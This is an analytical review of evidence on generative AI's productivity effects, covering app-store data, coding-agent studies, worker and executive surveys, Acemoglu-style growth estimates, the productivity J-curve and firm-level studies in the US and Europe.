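The increase in new apps has not led to more use of them. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also received more new products than at the start of 2025. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores, as measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for Google. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

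Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, even as niche products. That may be slightly too strong. If 14 percent of 100,000 apps reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 a month, up from at most 10,500 (21 percent of 50,000). More apps may therefore be reaching small audiences without adding to total use. The store data also miss apps that take longer than three months to catch on, as well as software that companies write for themselves.

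Because developers chose when to adopt, some of the measured increase may come from people who took up a tool just as they were starting a busy period. To test this, the researchers applied the same method to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adoption of Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23 percent increase, far smaller than the 109 percent for supervised agents.

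The autocomplete estimates are harder to trust. The researchers say these estimates agree with those of Cui and colleagues, but the two sets don't match closely for the same kind of output. Commits rose by 36 percent on GitHub and 14 percent in the company trials, while pull requests rose by 11 percent on GitHub and 26 percent in the trials.

The GitHub and company studies also differ on why gains grow over time. In the GitHub study, the effect on commits among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks jumped after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. In the company study, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release and instead linked rising output to accumulated use. This is weak evidence that better models don't matter, because few developers at the company still worked without AI to serve as a comparison.

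### Who gains most?

In most early experiments, less skilled workers gained the most from AI. New and less skilled customer-service agents resolved 30 to 34 percent more issues per hour, while the most experienced agents improved very little. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants answered an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. An AI assistant cut the gap by about three quarters, to 0.14. The gap widened to 0.20 when participants who had used AI answered follow-up questions without it.

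Other studies find that AI helps skilled workers more than others. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers had benefited. Beginners used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced programmers, but gained almost nothing.

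Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser for five months. It had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent and weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse.

The difference may depend on how much judgment the user needs. The customer-service assistant drew on past conversations at the same company, so a beginner could often follow its suggestions. A shopkeeper who asks for business advice has to work out which suggestions suit the shop, and a programmer has to notice when plausible code is wrong.

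Percentages can also hide who produces most of the extra output. In the GitHub data, supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, from an average of 0.4 a week, and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, from an average of 20.7. The least active developers therefore gained about one commit a week, and the most active gained about 13.

### Do the gains carry over to ordinary work?

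Participants in experiments often have advantages that ordinary workers lack. Researchers tell them to use AI, sometimes train them and usually choose a task that suits AI. Imas cites a survey in which only 36 percent of workers felt they had proper training in AI. The field studies of customer-service agents and corporate programmers are more realistic because participants were doing their normal jobs. But researchers chose those jobs partly because their output is easy to count, unlike that of most office work.

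People who choose their own tasks may also save time on work that matters little. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might save time by using AI to build an interactive chart that the project hardly needs.

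Even the estimates of value are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

The most thorough study of ordinary work, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.

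An earlier version, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. That is far below most experimental results but compatible with them. A worker who saves a quarter of the time on tasks that fill an eighth of the week saves about 3 percent overall.

Time savings varied with the employer's support. Where employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers offered all three, those shares were 93 and 28 percent, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers may invest more where chatbots are more useful, which may explain some of the difference, although the comparison was between workers in the same occupations.

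Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in the two years after ChatGPT launched. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT, and a study without the earlier records could easily have credited it to AI. After accounting for earlier differences, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

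The 2026 version raises the upper limit on the size of those effects from 1 percent to 2 percent and focuses more on how work itself changed. Among chatbot users, 85 percent spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. About 17 percent of users at supportive workplaces had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. Some of those tasks offset the time saved. About a third of the new AI-related work consisted of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and many teachers reported having to detect AI-written homework.

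Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. People often change occupations for better pay, so this comparison does not show that chatbots caused the raises.

The Danish results are now two years old and predate the coding agents in the 2026 studies. They also measure what workers earn, which can stay the same even if they produce more. Since recorded hours did not fall, the time saved could have raised productivity only if workers produced more or better work. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test that, because their data on company revenue ended in 2022.

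## How large an economy-wide gain would these task gains imply?

To estimate the economy-wide gain, economists scale each task-level saving by the share of the economy it affects. Writing press releases 40 percent faster, for example, would raise national productivity by far less than 40 percent, because press releases are a tiny part of the economy's output. Estimates for AI range from less than 0.1 to nearly 2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Most economists making these estimates use much the same formula but disagree about the inputs.

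### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. To a first approximation, the gain in national TFP equals the cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP × cost saving

Suppose payroll work accounts for 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent. Businesses can then run the same payrolls with labor and equipment worth 0.2 percent of GDP left over. If those resources produce about as much in other work as they did in payroll, national output rises by 0.2 percent with no extra inputs, which is TFP growth.

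The theorem assumes, as growth accounting does, that each input earns roughly what it adds to output. It also works best for small changes, because a very large saving would change payroll's share of the economy and the original 1 percent would no longer be the right weight. The calculation excludes entirely new products and faster scientific research.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the first ten years of generative AI. The calculation has four inputs:

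1. AI could substantially speed up about 20 percent of US work tasks. This comes from earlier research that scored tasks by their "exposure" to LLMs.
2. Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those exposed tasks within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of a task, roughly the average from the early experiments on customer service and professional writing.
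4. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53 percent, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

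The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Acemoglu's values.

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 0.66% |
| AI can speed up 40% of tasks, not 20% | 1.3% |
| Businesses use it for 50% of exposed tasks, not 23% | 1.4% |
| AI saves 50% of labor cost, not 27% | 1.2% |
| All three changes together | 5.3% |

The three changes together raise the gain eightfold because the inputs multiply, though no single change produces a boom. Someone moderately more optimistic than Acemoglu about each input can therefore arrive at a much larger estimate.

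The 23 percent is probably the weakest number. It comes from a different kind of AI and depends on the cost of AI, which has been falling fast. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007, which could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, with a $299 chip from 2024 that could do 15.1 trillion. Between the two, the price of a calculation fell by about 98 percent. They also cite research finding that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024.

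Exposure scores are a rough guide too. Bick and colleagues compared such scores with workers' reports of their AI use. The best scores accounted for 44 percent of the variation in use across tasks and 53 percent across occupations. The scores predicted that 54 percent of receptionists and 52 percent of chief executives would be using generative AI, but the actual shares were 8 percent and 80 percent. These errors partly cancel in a national total, so they matter less for Acemoglu's economy-wide estimate than for forecasts about particular jobs.

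### Two larger estimates

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 points, close to Acemoglu's, to 1.24. They drew on a wider set of studies, some of which found that AI could help with far more tasks or save more labor on each. They also expected cheaper computing to make many more of the exposed tasks worth automating. A second calculation in the paper uses historical comparisons instead of task estimates. It assumes that AI will raise growth as much as electricity or the information technology of the 1990s did, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

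Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 percent, three times what Acemoglu assumed. Scaled up to the whole economy, these savings imply an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year for a decade.

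That result requires the whole economy to adopt AI within ten years. The estimate of time saved also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting answers after the conversation. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. When Anthropic later accounted for tasks Claude failed, the estimate fell to roughly 1 point a year. The 80 percent is better read as an upper limit for well-chosen tasks than as a typical saving.

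### An estimate from reported time savings

Forecasts like these depend on how many tasks AI will eventually affect. Bick, Blandin and Deming avoided that problem by asking workers how much time AI was already saving them.

For the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), three economists asked people in November 2024 who had used generative AI how many more hours their previous week's work would have taken without it. A third of those who had used it that week said an hour or less, and a fifth said four hours or more. The average saving was 5.4 percent of users' work hours, or 1.4 percent of hours across all workers, including nonusers.

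The economists then treated the saved time as if it were extra labor:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × (hours saved ÷ hours worked), with each hour weighted by pay

Better-paid workers use AI more, so weighting by pay raises the time saving from 1.4 percent to about 1.9 percent. Multiplying that by labor's share, 0.57, gives a labor productivity gain of 1.1 percent. The multiplication is needed because extra labor without extra equipment raises output less than proportionally. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a saving of 1.6 percent of all hours, which implies a productivity gain of up to 1.3 percent between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025.

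The economists have not published a newer productivity estimate, but they have kept asking about time savings. These reached 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. If each saved hour still adds as much to productivity as it did in the 2025 estimate, the productivity gain is now about 1.8 percent.

The increase since late 2024 came entirely from greater use of AI. Time saved as a share of AI-assisted hours fell slightly, from 39 percent at the start of the series to 35 percent in mid-2026. This is surprising given how much the models improved. Newer users may get less out of AI than early adopters, or people may be poor judges of the time they save.

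These results are hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate. His inputs imply that AI will save 1.2 percent of labor after ten years (27 percent of the labor on 4.6 percent of tasks), and US workers reported nearly twice that after three and a half. They may well be overestimating their savings, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But even if the true savings are half what they reported, AI already saves about as much labor as Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. His estimate now looks too low as a forecast of time saved, though it could still be right about productivity if much of that time never becomes output.

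### Would the gain be visible?

A gain of 1.3 percent over about two and a half years and a gain of 1.8 percent over three and a half both equal roughly 0.5 percentage point a year. Most of the gain came early, and reported time savings have grown more slowly since late 2024, at a pace equivalent to only about 0.3 point a year.

Half a percentage point a year would matter a lot if it lasted, but it is small next to the ordinary quarterly swings in productivity growth. In the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) noted that US labor productivity growth slowed to 1.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after two strong quarters. The 0.8-point drop between those two quarters is larger than the annual effect of AI in the St. Louis Fed estimate.

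An extra 0.5 percentage point of productivity growth a year could take 16 years to distinguish from chance, even if economists knew the old trend exactly. Suppose annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one year's result does not affect the next. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points, which falls to 0.25 point after 16 years. The extra 0.5 point would then equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

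Acemoglu's estimated gain would be too small to detect in practice. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent would raise labor productivity by about 1 percent over ten years, or 0.1 percentage point a year, once businesses add equipment in step with their output. By the same calculation, an increase of that size would take 400 years to detect.

### Bottlenecks and slow-growing sectors

All of these estimates assume that the rest of the economy can make full use of whatever AI speeds up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, gives the example of a meeting. AI may help people prepare, but two people still have to find a time and turn up, which takes as long as it did four years ago.

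Bottlenecks like this matter more as AI improves. Suppose drafting documents accounts for 5 percent of a law firm's costs and AI cuts the cost of drafting by 90 percent. If the firm needs the same number of documents, its total costs fall by 4.5 percent. Drafting then makes up about 0.5 percent of the remaining costs, so a second 90 percent cut saves less than 0.5 percent. Larger savings would require AI to get better at the firm's other work, such as negotiating or appearing in court. If cheaper drafting leads clients to order many more documents, drafting remains a larger share of costs and later improvements are worth more.

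The same thing can happen between industries. When one sector becomes more productive, its prices fall, and customers may spend the savings on goods and services whose productivity is harder to raise. Musalem cites this effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, as one reason why large gains at firms may produce only a small national gain.

For example, suppose a fifth of spending goes to a sector where productivity grows by 5 percent a year, and the rest goes to sectors where it grows by 1 percent. National productivity growth is then 1.8 percent. If the fast sector's share of spending falls to 15 percent as its prices drop, national growth falls to 1.6 percent, even though productivity growth has not slowed in any sector. Musalem adds that the effect reverses if the products are close substitutes, because customers then shift toward the fast sector.

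Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, told Lichtenberg that whatever AI makes abundant will probably lose value. Statisticians adjust output for price changes, so falling prices hide a productivity gain only if the price index doesn't capture them. Lichtenberg's reading, that falling prices can cancel out the gain, therefore goes too far. The more lasting effect is that a product that gets cheaper can take up a smaller share of spending, so the next improvement in it adds less to economy-wide productivity.

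### When workers keep the time they save

The St. Louis Fed estimate is an upper limit because it treats every saved hour as an extra hour of work. Bick and his coauthors acknowledge that workers whose employers don't know about the time saved may take that time as leisure.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8 percent less time working because of it. Averaged across all workers, the saving was 1.4 percent, the same as in the first US estimate. About half of users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20 percent. For a typical user, a single task accounted for about 70 percent of the saving.

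The survey also asked users to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. Users spent an extra 1.3 percent of their time at work on leisure, and time savings were associated with greater job satisfaction even when output had not changed. Suh and Oh conclude that workers benefited mainly by having an easier workday.

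The result is good evidence against the assumption that saved time turns fully into output. If it did, workers who saved 10 percent of their time should have produced roughly 10 percent more. Suh and Oh compared similar workers and estimated an increase of zero, with a margin of error of only about 3 percent in either direction. However, people's guesses about their own time and output are bound to contain errors, which push a correlation toward zero.

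AI can raise output even if a survey finds no positive link between time saved and output. Suppose two analysts can each write reports twice as fast with AI. One writes the usual single report and then rests, while the other works as long as before and writes two. A survey of people like these would record time savings only for the first and extra output only for the second, so it would find no positive link between them, even though average output had risen by half.

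The increase in leisure also seems too small to account for all the time saved, and few chatbot users in the Danish survey took more breaks. So the share of saved time that becomes output is probably well below 100 percent, but nobody has measured it reliably. If half of the saved time became output, the updated US gain would fall from 1.8 percent to 0.9 percent.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the gain could also be real but missing from the statistics. Syverson, who developed the productivity J-curve with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, explains why in the Economic Innovation Group essay. To get much out of a new general-purpose technology, businesses have to train their staff and redesign how they work, which is an investment because it will help them produce more in later years. When a company pays its employees to redesign the organization around AI, the accounts record their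 hours and wages but no output, whereas if the employees put up a new office building, the accounts would record the building as output.

The table shows a hypothetical economy at each stage of the process. Hours worked and equipment stay constant, so measured output per hour and measured TFP move together.

| | Before AI | Reorganization | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services produced | 100 | 95 | 108 |
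| Training and redesign (uncounted) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 105 |

During the reorganization, employees spend 5 percent of their hours on training and redesign. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although employees produce as much as before if this uncounted investment is included in output.

In the payoff period everyone returns to ordinary work, and measured productivity rises nearly 14 percent, from 95 to 108. True output rises by only 8 percent. About 3 points of that are a return on the earlier training and redesign, like the return on a new machine, and better technology contributed the other 5. Since the accounts never recorded the investment, the whole gain shows up as TFP. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its true level, which gives the J-curve its name.

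The dip depends on how fast uncounted investment grows, not on its size. If businesses spent 5 percent of their hours on redesign every year, measured output would always be 5 percent too low, but its growth rate would be about right.

### Testing the J-curve

The J-curve theory predicts weak productivity growth after a new technology arrives, but growth would also be weak if the technology were a disappointment. Syverson and his coauthors found that for earlier technologies the period of understated productivity could last well over a decade, so a believer in the theory could explain away bad results for that long.

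To hide a gain of 0.5 percentage point a year for three and a half years, uncounted investment would have to have risen by about 1.75 percent of output. If the increase consisted entirely of employees' time, it would equal around 40 minutes a week for every worker in the country, or nearly two hours a week for each person who uses generative AI. These users say AI saves them a little over two hours a week, so almost all of that time would have to go into learning and reorganizing. Some large companies may be doing that much, and consultants and specialist teams could supply part of the investment. But it seems like a lot for a country where most firms report no AI use, so a smaller hidden gain is easier to believe.

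If the J-curve explanation is right, the firms that reorganized around AI first should also be the first to become more productive. The explanation becomes much less convincing if those firms have invested heavily for several years and are still no more productive than similar firms.

If the payoff from AI were close, more executives should also by now be telling investors about gains they already had. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examines about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 5,198 US companies. Lichtenberg reports that about 95 percent of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about gains that executives expected in the future, and that this share had not changed since 2023. Companies that spoke positively about AI had also increased their investment, which suggests that their optimism was sincere.

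### Electricity and computers

The first electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper Syverson cites, attributes much of the delay to factory buildings. Factories had run on a single steam engine that turned long shafts and belts, with the machines packed around them. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory in the order of the work. Often they had to wait until the old building had worn out to do this.

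Computers took less time to raise productivity growth. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, and the US productivity boom began 14 years later, in 1995. It lasted until 2004, with productivity growing nearly 3 percent a year. If generative AI followed the same schedule from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the boom would begin around 2036.

There are reasons to expect it sooner. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, about a quarter of US workers used a computer at work. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45 percent used generative AI. Generative AI runs on equipment workers already have, and an LLM can help write the software and training materials that a reorganization needs. Baily and colleagues also see early signs that generative AI makes research more efficient. More efficient research could keep productivity growing faster for a long time, whereas a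 one-time cost saving raises growth only while it spreads. But retraining people and changing how a company works are still slow. Aakash Kalyani, who co-wrote the earnings-call study, told Lichtenberg that new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across firms, occupations and regions, and that a lag of three to five years for AI "would be a huge change".

The precedents are also a selective sample. Economists remember electricity and the computer because they eventually raised productivity, though both first went through a long period of little gain. Many technologies that never raised productivity also showed little gain in their early years.

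## Have firms that use AI become more productive?

Most executives report that AI has not yet changed productivity at their firms. Several studies of company accounts find larger gains, but they mostly cover older kinds of AI and cannot easily separate the effect of AI from the strengths of the firms that choose to use it.

### Two surveys of executives

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia how AI had affected sales per employee at their firms over the past three years. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of the executives reported no effect. To average the answers, the economists counted each gain below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and each larger gain as 7.5 percent, and treated losses the same way. The average gain was 0.29 percent over the three years, or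 about 0.1 percent a year.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, nearly five times as much. American executives expected the largest gain, 2.3 percent. But 60 percent of all the executives expected no effect.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) got more positive answers from 734 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, in late 2025. They asked how AI had changed 11 outcomes, including revenue and employment, and subtracted the effect on employment from the effect on revenue. By this measure, AI raised revenue per employee by 0.6 percent in 2025. The executives' forecasts imply a further gain of 1.8 percent in 2026, and more than 2 percent in finance and high-skill services.

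| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Nearly 6,000 in four countries | 734 in the United States |
| Question | Effect on sales per employee | Separate effects on revenue and employment |
| Average gain so far | 0.29% over three years | 0.6% in 2025 |
| Average expected gain | 1.4% over three years (US: 2.3%) | 1.8% in 2026 |

The surveys give similar results for the typical firm. The median gain that executives expected in 2026 was zero, according to the online *AI Survey Appendix* to Baslandze and colleagues' paper. The average for 2025 was only a third of the 2026 average, so the 2025 median was almost certainly zero too. An average of 0.6 percent can arise when only a minority of firms gain. For example, if a fifth of executives chose the lowest positive answer, which Baslandze and colleagues count as 3 percent, and the rest reported no change,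 the average would be exactly 0.6 percent.

The average gains are harder to reconcile. US executives in the four-country survey estimated a productivity gain of less than 0.3 percent over three years, while those in the other survey estimated twice that for 2025 alone. Baslandze and colleagues still get 0.6 percent after weighting the answers to match the US economy by firm size and industry, so the mix of firms does not explain the difference. Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed worked on both surveys, so they do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

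The difference between the questions is a more likely explanation. An executive who has to sum up three years in one answer may dismiss a small gain as no effect, while a list of 11 outcomes offers more chances to think of a gain. If every firm that reported no effect to Yotzov and colleagues had in fact gained 0.5 percent, the four-country average would be about 0.7 percent instead of 0.29 percent.

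Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in their surveys are good at forecasting their own firms' sales and employment. That makes their answers more credible, but knowing how much of a change in sales AI caused is harder than predicting sales, because nobody at the firm can see how it would have done without AI. The survey also covers AI other than LLMs, and only 41 percent of the firms used LLMs to generate text.

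### Perceived gains and measured gains

Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. Executives at firms with fewer than 500 employees reported a gain of 1.7 percent, about three times what their answers about revenue and employment implied. Those at larger firms reported 2.1 percent, about twice what their answers implied.

The economists' explanation is that revenue gains are delayed. Staff may finish tasks sooner but spend much of the time they save on learning and experiments, which bring in revenue only later, as in the productivity J-curve. As evidence, they note that the productivity gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to the gains implied by the same executives' forecasts of revenue and employment for 2026. But executives who overestimate AI's effect on daily work, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, could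 easily overestimate next year's revenue too. Actual revenue for 2026 will be a better test.

Higher revenue per employee is also not always a gain for the economy. Executives whose main reasons for investing in AI included improving products or reaching customers reported productivity gains about one percentage point higher than others in the same sector. Those who invested to cut costs did not report reliably higher gains. Some of the revenue from new products and customers may have come from competitors or from higher prices.

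Profits show a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business), a share that had not changed. This is much higher than the 11 percent of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues about an effect on productivity, probably because McKinsey surveys keener users. In its 2025 survey, 88 percent of organizations used AI, compared with 18 percent of US firms in the Census survey. Profit also differs from productivity, since a firm can become more productive and pass the whole gain to customers in lower prices, or earn more by charging extra for a product with AI features. Still, AI use spread during the year, so one would expect the share of companies reporting an effect on profit to have risen.

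### Better firms adopt AI first

Researchers who use company accounts don't have to rely on executives' guesses, but firms choose whether to use AI, so users may have already differed from non-users before adopting it. Yotzov and colleagues matched their UK survey to company accounts and found that AI users were larger, paid higher wages and produced more per employee than non-users. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI.

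If well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, a simple comparison of users and non-users would attribute the effects of good management to AI. Suppose AI has no effect on productivity, and well-run firms raise productivity by 3 percent a year while badly run firms raise it by 1 percent. If only the well-run firms adopt AI, productivity will grow 2 percentage points a year faster at users than at non-users. Higher productivity can also lead to AI adoption, because a firm that is doing well has more money to spend on new technology.

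Researchers can remove part of the problem by checking whether adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. A more ambitious approach is to look for something that made some firms more likely to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Choosing at random which firms get AI is the cleanest solution, but it is rarely possible with established companies.

### American companies that hired AI specialists

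The largest gains in this research come from US public companies. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment by the share of a company's employees with AI skills, an approach Babina, Fedyk and colleagues had introduced earlier. Long (2026), in the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's series *Fact of the Week*, reports their main result, that companies where this share rose one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth between 2018 and 2024, and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. That is roughly one extra point a year, which would be very large if the whole economy shared it.

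A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ from the average, so the result compares a company that built up its AI staff much faster than usual with an average one. It does not estimate what a company gains by starting to use AI.

Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organization capital, which is lasting knowledge built into a company's systems and ways of working. For example, an insurer builds organization capital when it turns its best claims assessors' judgment into a system that new staff can follow. Using job descriptions, the researchers found this kind of work in 58 percent of AI jobs and 31 percent of other jobs. Only the AI jobs that involved it accounted for the productivity gains. The gains took several years to build up, and the researchers found none in the decade before. Since the national accounts mostly ignore investment in organization capital, these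 findings are some of the best evidence for the mechanism behind the J-curve, though not for its timing with LLMs.

Most of the AI in the study is older than ChatGPT. The measure of AI skills ranges from machine learning to generative AI and agents, but the data end two years after ChatGPT's release. The measure also counts AI specialists rather than users, so a law firm where every lawyer uses an LLM but nobody has AI skills would count as having invested nothing in AI.

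Self-selection is a smaller problem here than in a simple comparison of users and non-users. Acquisitions, offshoring, industry shocks and earlier productivity trends do not explain the results. But a new chief executive might hire AI specialists and close weak divisions in the same year, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the gains from the closures.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found no comparable gain in a similar group of companies. They used an LLM to score large US companies from 1 (no AI) to 5 (AI at the core of the business), based on what the companies wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Companies with higher scores did not have higher revenue per employee. Profit margins followed a J-curve, lower in the early stages of adoption and higher where AI was well established.

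The link with profit margins is weaker evidence than it seems. To score 5, a company must describe AI as a core part of its "strategy and financial performance", so profitable uses of AI are more likely to earn the top score. Technology companies also made up two thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 in 2025, and some of them profit from selling AI to others. Yu and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not causal.

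The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. A company can write a lot about AI without employing many specialists, and vice versa. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of this research, that data on inventing AI, using it, building it in-house and buying it from others can lead to different conclusions. Hiring is the more convincing measure of investment because it costs money, but it misses companies that rent their AI, as most firms that use LLMs do.

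### European firms and their American counterparts

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to solve the selection problem. It uses an investment survey and company accounts covering about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, all outside finance. It estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's labor productivity by 4 percent.

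Their method replaces each European firm's own decision about AI with the decisions of similar American firms. For example, they would match a German machine maker with American machine makers of similar size that invest, innovate, raise money and manage themselves in similar ways. If 40 percent of those American firms use AI, the German firm gets a value of 40 percent, whether or not it uses AI itself. The economists then test whether European firms with higher values are more likely to use AI and whether they are more productive.

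This works if the American rate is related to the German firm's productivity only because it reflects how useful AI is to that type of firm. In a column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the economists argue that American firms operate under different laws and institutions, so their choices should not depend on conditions in Europe. For example, a new manager or a lucky contract at the German firm can't influence how many American machine makers use AI.

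But similar firms in America and Europe may share the same advantages. Innovative, well-managed firms are likely to be more productive even without AI, and in America they are also more likely to use it. Because the economists matched firms on innovation and management, European firms with these strengths will tend to get high values. Adjusting for country, industry, year and firms' finances helps, but some of the 4 percent could still come from these strengths rather than from AI.

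The study also provides little evidence about LLMs. It counts a firm as an AI user if it uses "big data analytics and AI", and most of its data, which cover 2019 to 2024, predate the widespread use of generative AI at work. The gains came from capital deepening. Employment did not fall, and wages were higher.

Capital deepening accounts for only about 15 percent of the productivity gains that executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expect in 2026. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of AI spending at small firms and 54 percent at large ones, and accountants record these as running costs instead of investment. In 2019, a firm adopting AI often had to buy or build a system, but now it can rent an LLM by the month. Renting makes AI easier to adopt but may leave the firm with fewer lasting assets.

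### Losses after adoption

If reorganizing around AI is expensive, some firms should do worse at first. US factories apparently did with an earlier kind of AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers lost productivity after adopting industrial AI. During the transition, factories accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but that average leaves out the firms that did not recover.

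In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) reports a similar loss at US banks that adopted generative AI. Their return on equity, which is annual profit as a percentage of shareholders' funds, fell by 4.28 percentage points. It fell by 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones. Kikuchi attributes the decline to the cost of implementing AI, and suggests that large banks can spread that cost over a bigger business.

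This result deserves little weight. The data cover 809 institutions, but the estimate comes from only 10 banks that adopted AI and 36 that did not. A bank counted as an adopter if its reports to regulators mentioned any term on a list that included "digital transformation" as well as "ChatGPT". Adoption also dates from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and high interest rates hurt many smaller lenders.

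The size of the loss is implausible too. Kikuchi also estimates that annual profit fell by 0.46 percent of a bank's assets, or about $27 million for the median bank in the data, which has assets of $5.8 billion. The median large firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. AI costs could hardly explain a loss that big, even if banks spend many times more than other firms.

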